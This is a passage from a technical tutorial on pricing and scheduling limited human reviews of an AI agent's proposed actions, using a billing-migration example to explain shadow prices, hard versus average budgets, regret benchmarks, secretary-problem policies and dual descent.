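The ninth minute adds $7 to the whole-number choice, and the tenth adds $33. From 7 to 10 minutes, both columns rise by $45, an average of $15 a minute. So λ is useful for deciding whether to give the engineer another half-hour, but it is unreliable for the value of a single minute. After the tenth minute, the price drops to $10 because D is the next action to review.

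In the full billing example, every review counts as one unit and the budget is 20. Any λ between the 21st-highest and the 20th-highest value selects the right actions. Raising the budget to 21 would add the 21st-highest value, and lowering it to 19 would lose the 20th-highest.

### How much whole reviews can lose

The relaxed problem always has a best solution in which at most one action is partly reviewed. That action is usually called the split item, as in *The colored knapsack problem* (2026), which shows that two actions may be split when the problem has a second kind of limit.

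Dropping the split item leaves only whole reviews, which fit the budget. In the example, this leaves A and B and loses only a fraction of C's value. The best whole-number choice is worth at least as much as A and B, so the gap between the relaxed and whole-number optimum is always less than the value of the split item. If no item is split, the gap is zero. In the example, the bound is $45 and the actual gap is $18. Karlin and colleagues give a similar bound, using the largest value of any single item.

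Losing less than one action's value matters little when the budget covers dozens of reviews, but it can matter a lot when the budget covers only one or two. Suppose an engineer has 19 minutes for two reviews that each take 10 minutes and are each worth $1,000. The relaxed optimum is $1,900, but the engineer can finish only one review, worth $1,000. The split item could also be an action like the invoice deletion, whose review was worth $6,086, so an engineer should look at the actions closest to the price before letting them run.

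### Average budgets, hard budgets and fixed penalties

So far the list of actions has been fixed. When the list varies from day to day, a company has to decide what kind of limit it wants.

| Kind of limit | What it requires | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Average budget | The expected value of Σ c_t x_t is at most B | 20 reviews a day on average, so 30 on one day is acceptable if other days need fewer |
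| Hard budget | Σ c_t x_t is at most B in every run | Never more than 20 reviews in a day |
| Fixed penalty | No limit on the total; review when v_t is greater than a set charge times c_t | Every review worth more than $50 of the engineer's time, however many that is |

An average budget and a fixed penalty lead to the same kind of threshold. With an average budget, the company chooses λ so that the average amount of review meets the budget, whereas it bases a fixed penalty on the cost of the reviewer's time.

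A fixed penalty works well if the company can always find more reviewers at that cost, but it doesn't limit how many it will need. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a classifier that predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon. In their main scenario, an expert review costs 1 unit, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100. With a perfect reviewer, the system should ask for a review when a "safe" prediction has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, or a "too warm" prediction more than a 33% chance. A rule based on the classifier's confidence sent 31% of test days to the expert, and one based on a learned estimate of error sent 44%. When they applied the learned version to ten other river stations, a safeguard for unfamiliar data would have sent all the days to the expert. They also consider a limit of k reviews and prove that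 each additional review saves no more than the one before.

A fixed penalty can even make it best to review every action or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a case in which every unreviewed action carries the same expected harm. In this model, the best policy is to review everything if that harm is greater than the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. Reviewing some actions but not others can be best only if errors also spread from one unreviewed action to another.

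A charge for reviewing time can also rise with demand even when there is no set budget, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model.

### How a price that is right on average overspends

Suppose the company sets λ so that 5% of the agent's actions qualify for review. With 400 actions a day, that averages 20 reviews. If actions qualify independently, about 44% of days will have more than 20. This is acceptable under an average budget, but under a hard budget the reviews run out on those days, and any dangerous action that comes later runs unchecked. To reduce such days to about 5%, the company would have to raise λ until an average day had only 14 reviews, leaving about six unused. It can avoid much of this waste by adjusting λ as actions arrive.

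Real days probably vary more than this, because risky actions tend to cluster. A day spent switching over the payment system may have 40 actions above the price, while a day of copying records has 10. With two quiet days for every busy one, the average is still 20, but the engineer runs out of reviews halfway through the busy day, when they matter most.

A price can even miss an average budget on new cases. With a budget of 0.25 questions per task, Rajput and Vogelstein's agent averaged exactly 0.25 on the 52 problems they used to select the final version, but 0.417 on 417 new problems. With a budget of one question, one of two training runs averaged 1.072 and the other 0.859. They applied the price only during training, so nothing stopped the agent from asking more during the test.

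A related problem is that averaging across budgets lets an agent exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones, as Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They therefore learned a separate price for each budget when training agents to limit their own use of text, software calls and steps. When that price was the only penalty for going over budget, the agents' rate of success within budget averaged 7.5 percentage points below that of the best method. A simple rule that gave no credit to any run over budget came within 3.3 points of the best method. No method kept the agents within budget in every setting.

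A hard budget therefore needs a check outside the price rule. Before a review starts, the software should confirm that enough time is left to finish it:

review action t when v_t > λc_t and c_t ≤ B_t.

*Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which language-model agents overran their budgets, tests a safeguard of this kind. The safeguard reserves the cost of each call in advance and blocks the call if the budget is too small. It never overspent in 90 test runs. Another tool in the comparison recorded the cost only after each call returned, so it could block the next call but not the one that exceeded the budget. How long a human review will take is also uncertain in advance, so the software would have to reserve the longest time it might take.

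Some reviews should not depend on a price. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) prices cumulative costs but keeps separate rules for actions that an agent must never carry out without consent. If the company requires a person to approve every deletion of financial records, those reviews should come out of the budget first, and λ should apply to what remains.

### Ties and lumpy costs

In the six-action example, no price uses exactly 9 minutes. Just above $15, the engineer reviews A and B, which takes 7 minutes. Just below $15, the engineer also reviews C, for a total of 10 minutes. At exactly $15, whether the engineer reviews C depends on how the rule treats ties. *Proactive Service Agents* leaves the agent silent in a tie. The same convention here would leave C unreviewed and 2 minutes unused, while reviewing C would break a hard budget of 9 minutes.

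A price can't select the best whole-number choice either. Any price low enough to include E also includes C and D, because they are worth more per minute. An engineer who can see the whole list can fix this by hand, reviewing A and B and then using the last 2 minutes for E.

When the budget only has to be met on average, the company can instead choose at random. If lists like this one come up every day, the engineer can review C on two days out of three, which takes an average of 9 minutes a day and earns an average of $200. But the engineer then spends 10 minutes on some days and 7 on others.

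Ties are a bigger problem when scores are coarse. If the agent proposes 30 copying jobs with the same score and the price equals that score, the rule sends either all 30 or none of them to review. Selecting only five requires another criterion, such as a random draw.

### Pricing computation in language models

Language models can often answer better if they try a question several times and take the most common answer, but each attempt uses computing power. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier to decide how many attempts each question should get when the average number of attempts per question is limited.

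They first collected 48 answers to each of 200 competition mathematics questions and estimated how accurate a majority vote would be with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts. For a given λ, they chose the number of attempts b that maximized accuracy minus λb. Raising λ never increases the number of attempts, so they could find the right λ by binary search. They raised λ when the average number of attempts was too high and lowered it when the average was too low.

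This calculation requires knowing in advance how much extra attempts would help. Zhai and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict the choice the calculation would produce, using easily computed features such as the length of the question and how many numbers it contains. The table gives the results for the model DeepSeek-V3, with the average number of attempts used in brackets.

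| | Budget of 1.5 attempts | Budget of 2 | Budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price λ | 0.057 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Same number for every question | 51.8% (1.00) | 51.7% (2.00) | 51.7% (2.00) |
| Random number | 51.9% (1.49) | 51.7% (2.00) | 53.4% (2.98) |
| Trained classifier | 55.0% (1.45) | 56.2% (1.87) | 57.5% (2.73) |
| Priced solution | 55.5% (1.51) | 57.1% (1.95) | 58.6% (3.02) |

A price of 0.021 means that each extra attempt has to raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 2.1 percentage points. At that price, 77% of the questions got a single attempt. Most of the extra attempts went to questions of medium difficulty, because the model already got the easy ones right and kept getting the hardest ones wrong. The hardest questions are like the tax rule in the billing migration, which is very risky but the engineer can rarely correct it.

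At a budget of 3, the classifier scored 5.8 points higher than equal treatment, partly because it used more attempts, while equal treatment had to stop at 2. The classifier's 4.1-point lead over random allocation is a fairer measure of what the pricing added, because random allocation used slightly more attempts than the classifier. On a set of easier school problems, the price fell to zero at budgets of 2 and 3, because the average would reach only 1.77 attempts even if attempts were free.

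The classifier matched between 91% and 99% of the priced choices in these results. A separate test over ten random splits of the data from three models is probably a better guide to new questions. In that test, the classifier matched 82% and fell 1.9 points short of the priced solution. A simpler classifier matched 75% even though it gave nearly every question one attempt and had hardly learned to allocate. Match rate would be even more misleading for the billing agent, because a policy that never sent an action for review would match the priced solution on 380 of the 400 actions, or 95%. A company training a policy this way should instead measure how much value the policy loses.

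Zhai and colleagues also state that the priced solution is always exactly optimal, even with whole-number choices. The six-action example contradicts this, since the dual gives $200 and the best whole-number choice gives $182. Their proof omits solutions in which the budget forces one choice to be fractional. In practice they mix two neighbouring solutions at random to match the budget exactly on average. This closes the gap, but only for a budget that has to hold on average.

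A limit on average use is usually enough for computation, because a company can use more on one question and less on the next. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) instead caps the total for a fixed set of questions, but attempts can still be moved freely within that set. Human review is less flexible, because an engineer can't use tomorrow's hours to check a deletion today. The value of extra computation is also much easier to measure. Zhai and colleagues made 38,400 model calls to find out what extra attempts were worth, whereas an engineer can't review the same action 48 times without being influenced by the earlier reviews.

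## Choose the oracle to compare against

So far, we have measured a policy's regret against an oracle that knows all 400 review values at the start of the day. Research on limited budgets also uses other oracles, and the same policy can have zero regret against one and high regret against another.

### Four benchmarks

The four benchmarks below all assume that the distribution of review values is known and that reviews do not change later actions.

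| Benchmark | How it works | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed threshold | Sets one threshold before the day starts and reviews every action above it until the budget runs out | Review the first 20 actions worth more than $800 |
| Best online policy | Decides on each action as it arrives, taking the remaining budget into account | Lower the threshold in the afternoon if many reviews are left |
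| Hindsight optimum | Sees all the review values in advance | Review the 20 most valuable actions |
| Fluid benchmark | Has to stay within the budget only on average | Review 25 actions on a busy day and 15 on a quiet one |

The fixed threshold has to come from the distribution, not from the day's list, because a threshold chosen after seeing the list could select the same actions as the hindsight optimum.

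On average, each benchmark in the table is worth at least as much as the one above it:

best fixed threshold ≤ best online policy ≤ expected hindsight optimum ≤ fluid benchmark.

The first inequality holds because a fixed threshold is itself an online policy.

The second holds because each day the online policy reviews some set of at most 20 actions, while the hindsight optimum reviews the best such set. The hindsight optimum therefore does at least as well every day, and so also on average.

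For the third, let y_t(v) be the probability that the hindsight optimum reviews action t when that action is worth v. Consider a rule that reviews action t with probability y_t(v), whatever the other actions are worth. This rule has the same expected value and expected number of reviews as the hindsight optimum. Since that number is at most 20, the rule meets the budget on average, and the fluid benchmark is the best rule that does so. *A Re-solving Heuristic with Uniformly Bounded Loss for Network Revenue Management* (Bumpensanti and Wang, 2018) gives a short version of this argument for airlines deciding which bookings to accept.

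### Two actions and one review

Suppose there are two actions, the budget covers one review, and the value of reviewing each action is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

If the best online policy skips the first action, it can expect 1/2 from the second. It therefore reviews the first action when its value is above 1/2. This happens half the time, and the value is then 3/4 on average. The policy earns

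1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8.

The hindsight optimum is to review whichever action is worth more. The larger of the two values is below x with probability x², so its average is 2/3.

The fluid benchmark reviews every action worth more than 1/2. Each of the two actions has an even chance of qualifying, so the benchmark uses one review on average, for an expected value of 2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/4. But a quarter of the time it uses two reviews, which a hard budget of one would not allow.

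With a fixed threshold s, at least one action qualifies with probability 1 − s², and the reviewed action is worth (1 + s)/2 on average. The product is largest at s = 1/3, where it equals 16/27.

| Benchmark | Expected value | Regret of the best online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed threshold | 16/27 ≈ 0.593 | −0.032 |
| Best online policy | 5/8 = 0.625 | 0 |
| Hindsight optimum | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.042 |
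| Fluid benchmark | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.125 |

No policy can beat the best online policy without seeing the future or exceeding the budget, but the best online policy's regret still ranges from slightly negative to 0.125.

### What regret against each benchmark measures

Regret against the best online policy measures only poor allocation. That policy is easy to compute with one budget and a known distribution, but much harder with several budgets.

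Regret against the hindsight optimum includes the value of knowing the future as well as the policy's shortfall from the best online policy. Bumpensanti and Wang call that shortfall "revenue loss" and use "regret" for the shortfall from the hindsight optimum. The difference between the two is often small. Arlotto and Gurvich's fixed bound applies when review values can take only finitely many levels, but for values spread evenly over a range, *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations* (2019) shows that the difference grows like log T.

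The gap can be larger when values fall into two separate ranges. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Multi-Secretary Problem via Bellman Certificates* (Zhang, 2026) proves that it can grow like (log T)² if the budget matches the expected number of values in the upper range. The billing migration could be such a case, with many routine actions, about 20 dangerous ones and 20 reviews. (log T)² eventually grows much more slowly than √T. But Arlotto and Gurvich also show that their fixed bound gets worse as the rarest level gets rarer. If one of three levels has a probability of about 1/√T, even the best online policy can lose an amount of order √T.

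Subtracting a penalty from the oracle's score can remove the advantage of foresight. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) uses this method to tighten upper bounds. In the two-action example, suppose we subtract v_2 − 1/2 whenever the oracle saves its review for the second action. This penalty is the amount by which v_2 exceeds its expected value, so it is negative and raises the score when v_2 falls short. For an online policy, the penalty would average zero, because the policy decides before seeing v_2. The oracle now chooses between v_1 and v_2 − (v_2 − 1/2) = 1/2. The larger of these averages 5/8, which is the value of the best online policy. In bigger problems, finding the exact penalty is as hard as finding the best policy, but an approximate penalty can still give a tighter bound.

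The fluid benchmark is the easiest to compute, since it needs only the distribution and one shadow price, but it can be well above what any policy can achieve. Suppose each of the 400 actions has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the score identifies the dangerous ones perfectly. The engineer reviews each dangerous action until the 20 reviews run out. The hindsight optimum can do no better, so regret against it is zero. The engineer and the hindsight optimum both catch about 18.3 dangerous actions on average, because some days have fewer than 20 and on days with more, the extra ones go unreviewed. The fluid benchmark is 20. With 40,000 actions and 2,000 reviews, the gap grows from 1.7 to about 17, in line with √T. Arlotto and Gurvich chose the hindsight optimum as their benchmark because the fluid one is not generally achievable.

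By the ordering above, a policy with small regret against the fluid benchmark also has small regret against the other three. Large regret against the fluid benchmark is harder to interpret, because some of that regret may be unavoidable.

Comparing a policy with the best fixed threshold shows whether adjusting during the day is worth the trouble. Arnosti and Ma (2021), in *Tight Guarantees for Static Threshold Policies in the Prophet Secretary Problem*, study independent values from known distributions that arrive in random order. They prove that with k reviews, the best fixed threshold earns at least a share

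1 − e^(−k) k^k / k!

of the expected hindsight optimum. That is 63% for one review and 91% for 20. With 20 reviews, the company can achieve this by setting the threshold so that 20 actions qualify on average.

No fixed threshold can guarantee a larger share. In the worst case, nearly all actions have the same value, but very rarely one is worth far more. A low threshold uses up the reviews on ordinary actions, while a high one saves them for a disaster that usually doesn't come. An adaptive policy can hold back a few reviews and use them on ordinary actions late in the day.

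### Differences and ratios

Regret in dollars is hard to interpret without the amount at stake. A regret of $18,000 is small if the best 20 reviews would have avoided $1 million of harm, but most of the total if they would have avoided $20,000. The alternative is to divide the policy's value by the oracle's. A policy's competitive ratio is the smallest share of the oracle's value it achieves across all the cases it might face. Some papers use the inverse, so a policy that guarantees half the oracle's value is "2-competitive".

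A ratio is also more informative when the budget is small compared with the number of actions. If no review is worth more than 1 unit, 20 reviews are worth at most 20 units in total. A proof that regret is at most √400 = 20 is then useless, because a policy that never reviews anything would satisfy it. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013) make the same point in *Bandits with Knapsacks* about a shop with little stock and many customers. They state their regret bounds in terms of the oracle's total value and the smallest budget.

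Regret may not distinguish good policies from bad ones when someone could arrange the actions to defeat the policy. In *The Best of Many Worlds*, Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020) compare their algorithms with the hindsight optimum over T requests. If the requests come independently from one distribution, even an unknown one, regret grows no faster than √T. If an adversary chooses the requests, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T, so they instead bound the ratio between the optimum's total reward and the algorithm's.

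When each request uses one unit, the share of the hindsight optimum they guarantee over long runs is the budget divided by the number of requests, and no algorithm can guarantee more. For the billing engineer, that share is 20/400, or 5%. Choosing 20 actions at random would also earn at least 5% on average, so this guarantee is too weak to help choose a policy for ordinary days.

An algorithm with low regret can still have a poor competitive ratio. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (2015) proves that no algorithm can have both sublinear regret and a constant competitive ratio in problems where changing a decision incurs a penalty. Balseiro and colleagues prove both kinds of guarantee for one algorithm, but its competitive ratio gets worse as the budget gets tighter.

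A low ratio can also result from the choice of oracle. AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimal Stopping*, list the best possible ratios against the hindsight optimum when there is only one item to choose, which corresponds to a single review:

| What the policy knows | Best guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| One distribution that all values share | about 74.5% |
| A separate distribution for each value | 50% |
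| Only that all values share some unknown distribution | about 37% |

They then study an intermediate case, where the true distribution is one of several known candidates. For example, a company might know what quiet days and payment-switching days look like without knowing which kind of day has just begun. When all values are drawn from the true distribution, the best guaranteed share of the hindsight optimum falls towards 37% as the number of candidates grows. An algorithm can still get as close as desired to the best online policy, but getting closer takes more computation.

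One of their examples has three observations and two candidate distributions. The best policy that ignores earlier observations earns about 4, the best online policy earns about 5, and the hindsight optimum is about 6. A policy that earns 4 could gain about 1 by learning from earlier observations, but no online policy can close the remaining gap of about 1 to the hindsight optimum.

### What the oracle knows about each action

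The hindsight optimum uses every action's review value, but each value is an average over whether the action is right or wrong. Reviewing the invoice deletion was worth $6,086 because the deletion had a 2% chance of being wrong. The review would be worth $319,980 if the deletion were known to be wrong, and −$320 if it were known to be right. An oracle given the scores is therefore very different from one given the actual errors.

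Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The engineer can review 100 of them and catches every error in those. Every action has the same score, so the score doesn't help the engineer choose which to review.

An oracle that sees the errors uses its 100 reviews only on wrong actions. There are 100 wrong actions a day on average, but some days have fewer and others have more than it can review, so it catches about 96 on average. Any online policy that uses all 100 reviews catches 10 on average, because each action it picks has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the earlier reviews found.

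The regret in the first case is about 86 errors. With 10,000 actions and 1,000 reviews, the oracle catches about 988 errors and the policy catches 100, so regret rises to 888. Under any policy, regret grows in proportion to the number of actions. An oracle given only the scores would catch 10 errors in the first case, the same as the policy, so regret against it would be zero. All of the linear regret therefore comes from information the policy lacks.

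The score usually gives some information. Suppose it flags 20% of the actions, and 40% of the flagged actions are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 10%. Now suppose a policy splits its reviews equally between flagged and unflagged actions.

| | Errors caught on average |
|---|---|
| Oracle that sees the errors | 96 |
| Oracle that sees all the scores in advance | 40 |
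| Best online policy | 40 |
| Policy that splits its reviews equally | 21 |

The policy catches 75 fewer errors than the oracle that sees the errors. It misses 56 of these because of missing information, and only a better score would help catch them. It misses the other 19 because of poor allocation, and could catch them with the current scores by reviewing only flagged actions. Knowing the scores in advance wouldn't help, because there are always more than enough flagged actions to fill the review budget.

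A similar split is possible with real results from Shah and colleagues, who included an oracle in their test on chest X-rays. When both kinds of error cost the same and radiologists could review 10% of the images, the oracle gained 0.1000 per image, meaning that every review corrected an error. The value ranking gained 0.0883 and the uncertainty ranking 0.0743, which is 0.0257 short of the oracle. At least 0.0140 of that shortfall came from poor allocation, since the value ranking avoided it without seeing the correct answers, so at most 0.0117 came from missing information.

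### Oracles in published work

Published regret bounds are hard to compare because their oracles have different advantages.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to busy experts. The oracle is the optimal policy with the same queue and the same confidence levels. Its only advantage is being given the model's accuracy at each confidence level, so regret measures only the loss from having to learn those accuracies.

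In bandits with knapsacks, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and costs until a budget runs out. Badanidiyuru and colleagues use as their oracle the best online policy that knows the reward and cost distributions. They doubt it can be computed efficiently, so they compare against an upper bound on its value, the fluid value of the best fixed mixture of options. A single fixed option would be too weak a benchmark. For example, if two engineers can each do 20 reviews, always choosing one gives 20 reviews, while alternating gives 40.

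*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), on content moderation with limited human reviewers, uses a fluid benchmark. Saketos and colleagues point out that this benchmark assumes reviewers see each admitted post immediately, so regret measured against it also includes the effects of waiting.

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos et al., 2026) compares a classifier with an oracle that can consult an expert for free. The classifier's regret can still be sublinear, because it learns from the expert's labels and needs fewer of them over time. With a fixed review budget and errors that stay unpredictable, regret against this oracle would grow in proportion to T.

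### Matching the benchmark to the question

The oracle should have the same information and budget as the policy, except for the factor the question is about.

| Question | Oracle |
|---|---|
| Could a better policy do more with the same scores and reviews? | Best online policy |
| How much would it help to see the day's actions in advance? | Hindsight optimum, compared with the best online policy |
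| How much would a perfect score help? | One that sees which actions are wrong, compared with one that sees only the scores |
| Is it worth adjusting the threshold during the day? | Best fixed threshold |
| Are 20 reviews enough? | One with unlimited free reviews |

If the best online policy is too hard to compute, the company can first measure its policy's regret against the fluid benchmark. If the regret is small, the policy needs no further improvement. If it is large, the company should simulate many days and compare the policy with the hindsight optimum before concluding that the policy allocates reviews badly.

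## Decide online when to spend a review

A company that knows the distribution of review values can compute the best online policy exactly. This assumes that the values are independent draws from that distribution, the engineer learns each value as soon as the action arrives, every review uses one unit of the budget, and reviews do not change later actions.

### The value of holding a review back

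Let J_s(b) be the total value the engineer can expect with s actions still to come and b reviews left. Reviewing the next action is worth v. If the engineer passes, the rest of the day is worth J_{s−1}(b). If the engineer reviews the action, the total is v + J_{s−1}(b − 1). Reviewing is therefore better when

v > J_{s−1}(b) − J_{s−1}(b − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of holding b reviews for the remaining actions minus the value of holding b − 1. It is the price of the budget at that moment, like λ, but it changes after every action. Zhang derives this threshold from the recursion

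J_s(b) = E[max{J_{s−1}(b), v + J_{s−1}(b − 1)}],

where E is the average over the possible values of v. The calculation starts at the end of the day, where J_0(b) = 0.

Suppose v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and call the threshold θ. Then v exceeds θ with probability 1 − θ, and by (1 − θ)/2 on average, so the recursion becomes

J_s(b) = J_{s−1}(b) + (1 − θ)²/2.

One review is worth 1/2 with one action left and 5/8 with two, as in the earlier two-action example. With three actions left, θ is 5/8, so the value rises to 5/8 + (3/8)²/2 = 0.695.

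Now suppose the engineer has two reviews and three actions left. If the engineer passes on the next action, the two reviews will cover both remaining actions and earn an average of 1. If the engineer reviews it, the remaining review will earn an average of 5/8. The threshold is the difference, 3/8, and the two reviews are worth 1 + (5/8)²/2 = 1.195. The hindsight optimum would earn 1.25, so even the best online policy has a regret of 0.055.

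| Actions left | 1 review | 2 reviews | 3 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 1.195 | 1.500 |
| 4 | 0.742 | 1.320 | 1.742 |

The thresholds for four actions come from the row for three. They are 0.695 with one review left, 0.5 with two and 0.305 with three. An engineer with more reviews left can be less selective.

A simple rule comes close to this policy. With b reviews left and s actions left, including the current one, the engineer reviews an action if its value is in the top b/s of the distribution. For two reviews and three actions, this gives a threshold of 1/3 instead of 3/8. When the agent proposes deleting the invoice table as action 137, the engineer has 11 reviews for 264 actions, so the deletion has to be in the top 4.2% to get a review. At the start of the day, the cutoff was the top 5%. The rule has become stricter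 because the engineer has used nine reviews, about two more than an even pace.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

The table below compares the simple rule with fixed thresholds when values are uniform between 0 and 1. The hindsight optimum is a total value of about 19.5 over 400 actions and about 1,950 over 40,000. The bounds for the moving threshold come from the per-step loss formula in *The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations*.

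| Policy | Regret with 400 actions, 20 reviews | Regret with 40,000 actions, 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold at 0.95 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Best fixed threshold | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Moving threshold, top b/s | at most 0.13 | at most 0.24 |

The best fixed threshold is about 0.925, slightly below the 0.95 that 20 of the 400 actions exceed on average. With a threshold of 0.95, the engineer has reviews left over on many days, and each one could have added almost a full unit of value. Lowering it to 0.925 nearly always uses up the budget, though on slightly less valuable actions. Adjusting the threshold during the day gains little more, because the values are uniformly distributed and the top 20 are almost equal. It would gain more if a few actions were worth far more than the rest.

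Regret under a fixed threshold grows like √T because the threshold doesn't adjust to how many reviews have been used. Arlotto and Gurvich point out that decisions under such a policy are independent, so the total number of reviews varies too much and the budget tends to run out too soon.

Their own policy compares the share of budget left, b/s, with a few fixed cut-offs. Suppose 4% of the agent's actions are dangerous, 10% are moderately risky and the rest are routine. Reviewing every dangerous action means reviewing 4% of all actions, and adding the moderately risky ones raises that to 14%. The cut-off is halfway between, at 9%. The engineer reviews only dangerous actions when b/s is below 9%, and moderately risky ones as well when it is above.

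On an average day, the engineer starts with enough reviews for 5% of the actions but uses them on only 4% of the actions that arrive, so the ratio of reviews left to actions left slowly rises. It reaches 9% around action 320, with about seven reviews and 80 actions left. If the ratio rises further, the engineer also reviews moderate actions, which brings it back down. The ratio stays near 9% until almost the end, so the engineer catches nearly all the dangerous actions and still uses the spare reviews. The policy makes some mistakes in the last few actions. For example, with two actions and one review left, it reviews the next action if its value is above the median, but the correct threshold is the mean. These mistakes don't accumulate over a longer run, so regret stays below a fixed bound.

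This bound relies on values repeating. If the engineer skips reviewing a moderate action that deserved it, a later one will probably have exactly the same value. With continuous values, no later action is an exact replacement, so the loss is permanent.

*The Multisecretary Problem with Continuous Valuations* explains why these losses still add up slowly. When the budget is a fixed share of the actions, the engineer can predict the right threshold to within about 1/√s. A decision can be wrong only if the value falls inside that range, which happens with probability about 1/√s, and the mistake then loses about 1/√s. The expected loss per decision is therefore about 1/s, and the sum from s = 1 to T grows like log T. For uniform values, the regret is at most log(T + 1)/8, and when the budget covers half the actions, it can't be lower than log(T)/16 − 1/4.

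| Distribution of values | Growth of the best policy's regret |
|---|---|
| Finitely many levels | Stays below a fixed bound |
| Continuous, with plenty of values near the threshold | log T |
| Two separate ranges, with the budget matching the upper one | (log T)² |
| Continuous, but thinning out towards zero at the threshold | A power of T, such as T^(1/4) |

The last two rows are from Zhang's paper. If the density of values is proportional to the distance from the threshold, the power is 1/4. As values near the threshold get scarcer, the power approaches 1/2, the same as for a fixed threshold. Besbes and colleagues note that published bounds for finitely many levels get worse as the number of levels grows. A company that sorts actions into three risk classes can rely on those bounds more than one that scores them from 0 to 100.

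### Planning again after every action

The dynamic program gets too large when there are several budgets, such as minutes from both an engineer and an accountant. The company can instead solve the relaxed problem again as each action arrives, using the remaining budget and the expected number of actions of each kind. Vera and Banerjee (2019) study a policy of this type in *The Bayesian Prophet*. The policy estimates the probability that each choice would prove a mistake once all the arrivals are known, and takes the choice with the lower probability.

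Suppose a moderately risky action arrives with 200 actions and 12 reviews left. The company expects eight dangerous actions, which leaves four reviews for about 20 moderate ones. In the relaxed problem, the company reviews 20% of the moderate actions. This is below one-half, so letting the action pass is less likely to be wrong than reviewing it. With 18 reviews left, the share would be 50%, the point where the rule switches to reviewing. Eighteen reviews for 200 actions is 9%, the same cut-off as before.

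The company can also simulate the rest of the day many times and count how often the best allocation in hindsight includes a review of the current action. This method is easier when the distribution changes during the day, and it has a similar guarantee.

The proof starts from the hindsight optimum and replaces its choices with the online policy's, one at a time. The value lost through these replacements adds up to the regret. With finitely many kinds of action, the probability that a replacement loses value falls exponentially with the number of actions left, so the expected regret stays bounded however long the run is. The bound holds for several budgets and many patterns of arrival, including ones that change over time, but the company has to know how actions arrive.

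### Actions in random order

Sometimes the company has no distribution to plan with. *Random-Order Models* (Gupta and Singla, 2020) describes a setting in which an adversary chooses the values but they arrive in random order. The company can then use early actions to estimate what later ones will be like.

*A multiple-choice secretary algorithm with applications to online auctions* (Kleinberg, 2005) introduced the version of this problem with several choices. According to *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem*, Kleinberg's algorithm achieves at least 1 − 5/√k of the hindsight optimum with k reviews. That is 89% for 2,000 reviews and 50% for 100, but the formula is negative for the billing engineer's 20, so it gives no guarantee there. *A Knapsack Secretary Problem with Applications* guarantees 1/e, or about 37%, for any number of reviews that each use the same amount of the budget. It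 also guarantees a constant share when reviews use different amounts. No algorithm can guarantee that if the actions arrive in the worst possible order.

If no review is worth more than 1 unit, Kleinberg's guarantee implies a regret of order √k. *Additively Competitive Secretaries* (2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate in every case. The proof uses two cases that look alike for a long time. Taking options worth one-half is right in only one of them, and each mistake loses one-half. By the time an algorithm can tell the cases apart, it has already lost an amount of order √k.

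The billing actions do not arrive in random order, because the agent has to copy the records before it can delete the old tables. If the engineer sets a threshold from the morning's actions, it will be too low for the afternoon.

### Dual descent

Dual descent needs neither a known distribution nor a separate learning period. It keeps one price, raises it when the engineer uses reviews faster than planned, and lowers it otherwise. Lu, Balseiro and Mirrokni (2020), in *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems*, and later Balseiro and colleagues analysed a general family of such methods. The simplest version works like this:

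1. Choose a starting price λ_1 and a step size η.
2. When action t arrives, review it if v_t > λ_t and a review is left.
3. Update the price with λ_{t+1} = max{0, λ_t + η(x_t − B/T)}.
4. Repeat for the next action.

B/T is the planned number of reviews per action, which is 0.05 in the billing example. A review therefore raises the price by 0.95η and a pass lowers it by 0.05η, so one review and 19 passes leave it unchanged. If review costs differ, c_t x_t replaces x_t in the update, and the review condition becomes v_t > λ_t c_t. After the budget runs out, x_t is still 1 for an action that would have qualified for review at the current price.

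This example applies the method to eight actions with a budget of two reviews, so B/T is 0.25. The price starts at $500, and the step size is $200. Each review raises the price by $150, and each pass lowers it by $50.

| Action | Price | Value of the review | Decision | Reviews left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $300 | Pass | 2 |
| 2 | $450 | $600 | Review | 1 |
| 3 | $600 | $200 | Pass | 1 |
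| 4 | $550 | $500 | Pass | 1 |
| 5 | $500 | $400 | Pass | 1 |
| 6 | $450 | $900 | Review | 0 |
| 7 | $600 | $100 | Pass | 0 |
| 8 | $550 | $700 | Qualifies, but no review is left | 0 |

The engineer earns $1,500, while the hindsight optimum reviews actions 6 and 8 and earns $1,600. The regret is $100.

Three actions qualified although the budget covered two, and the price ended at $700, or $200 above its start. This is no coincidence. Each qualifying action beyond the plan raises the price by η in total, so as long as the price stays above zero,

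qualifying actions = B + (final price − starting price)/η.

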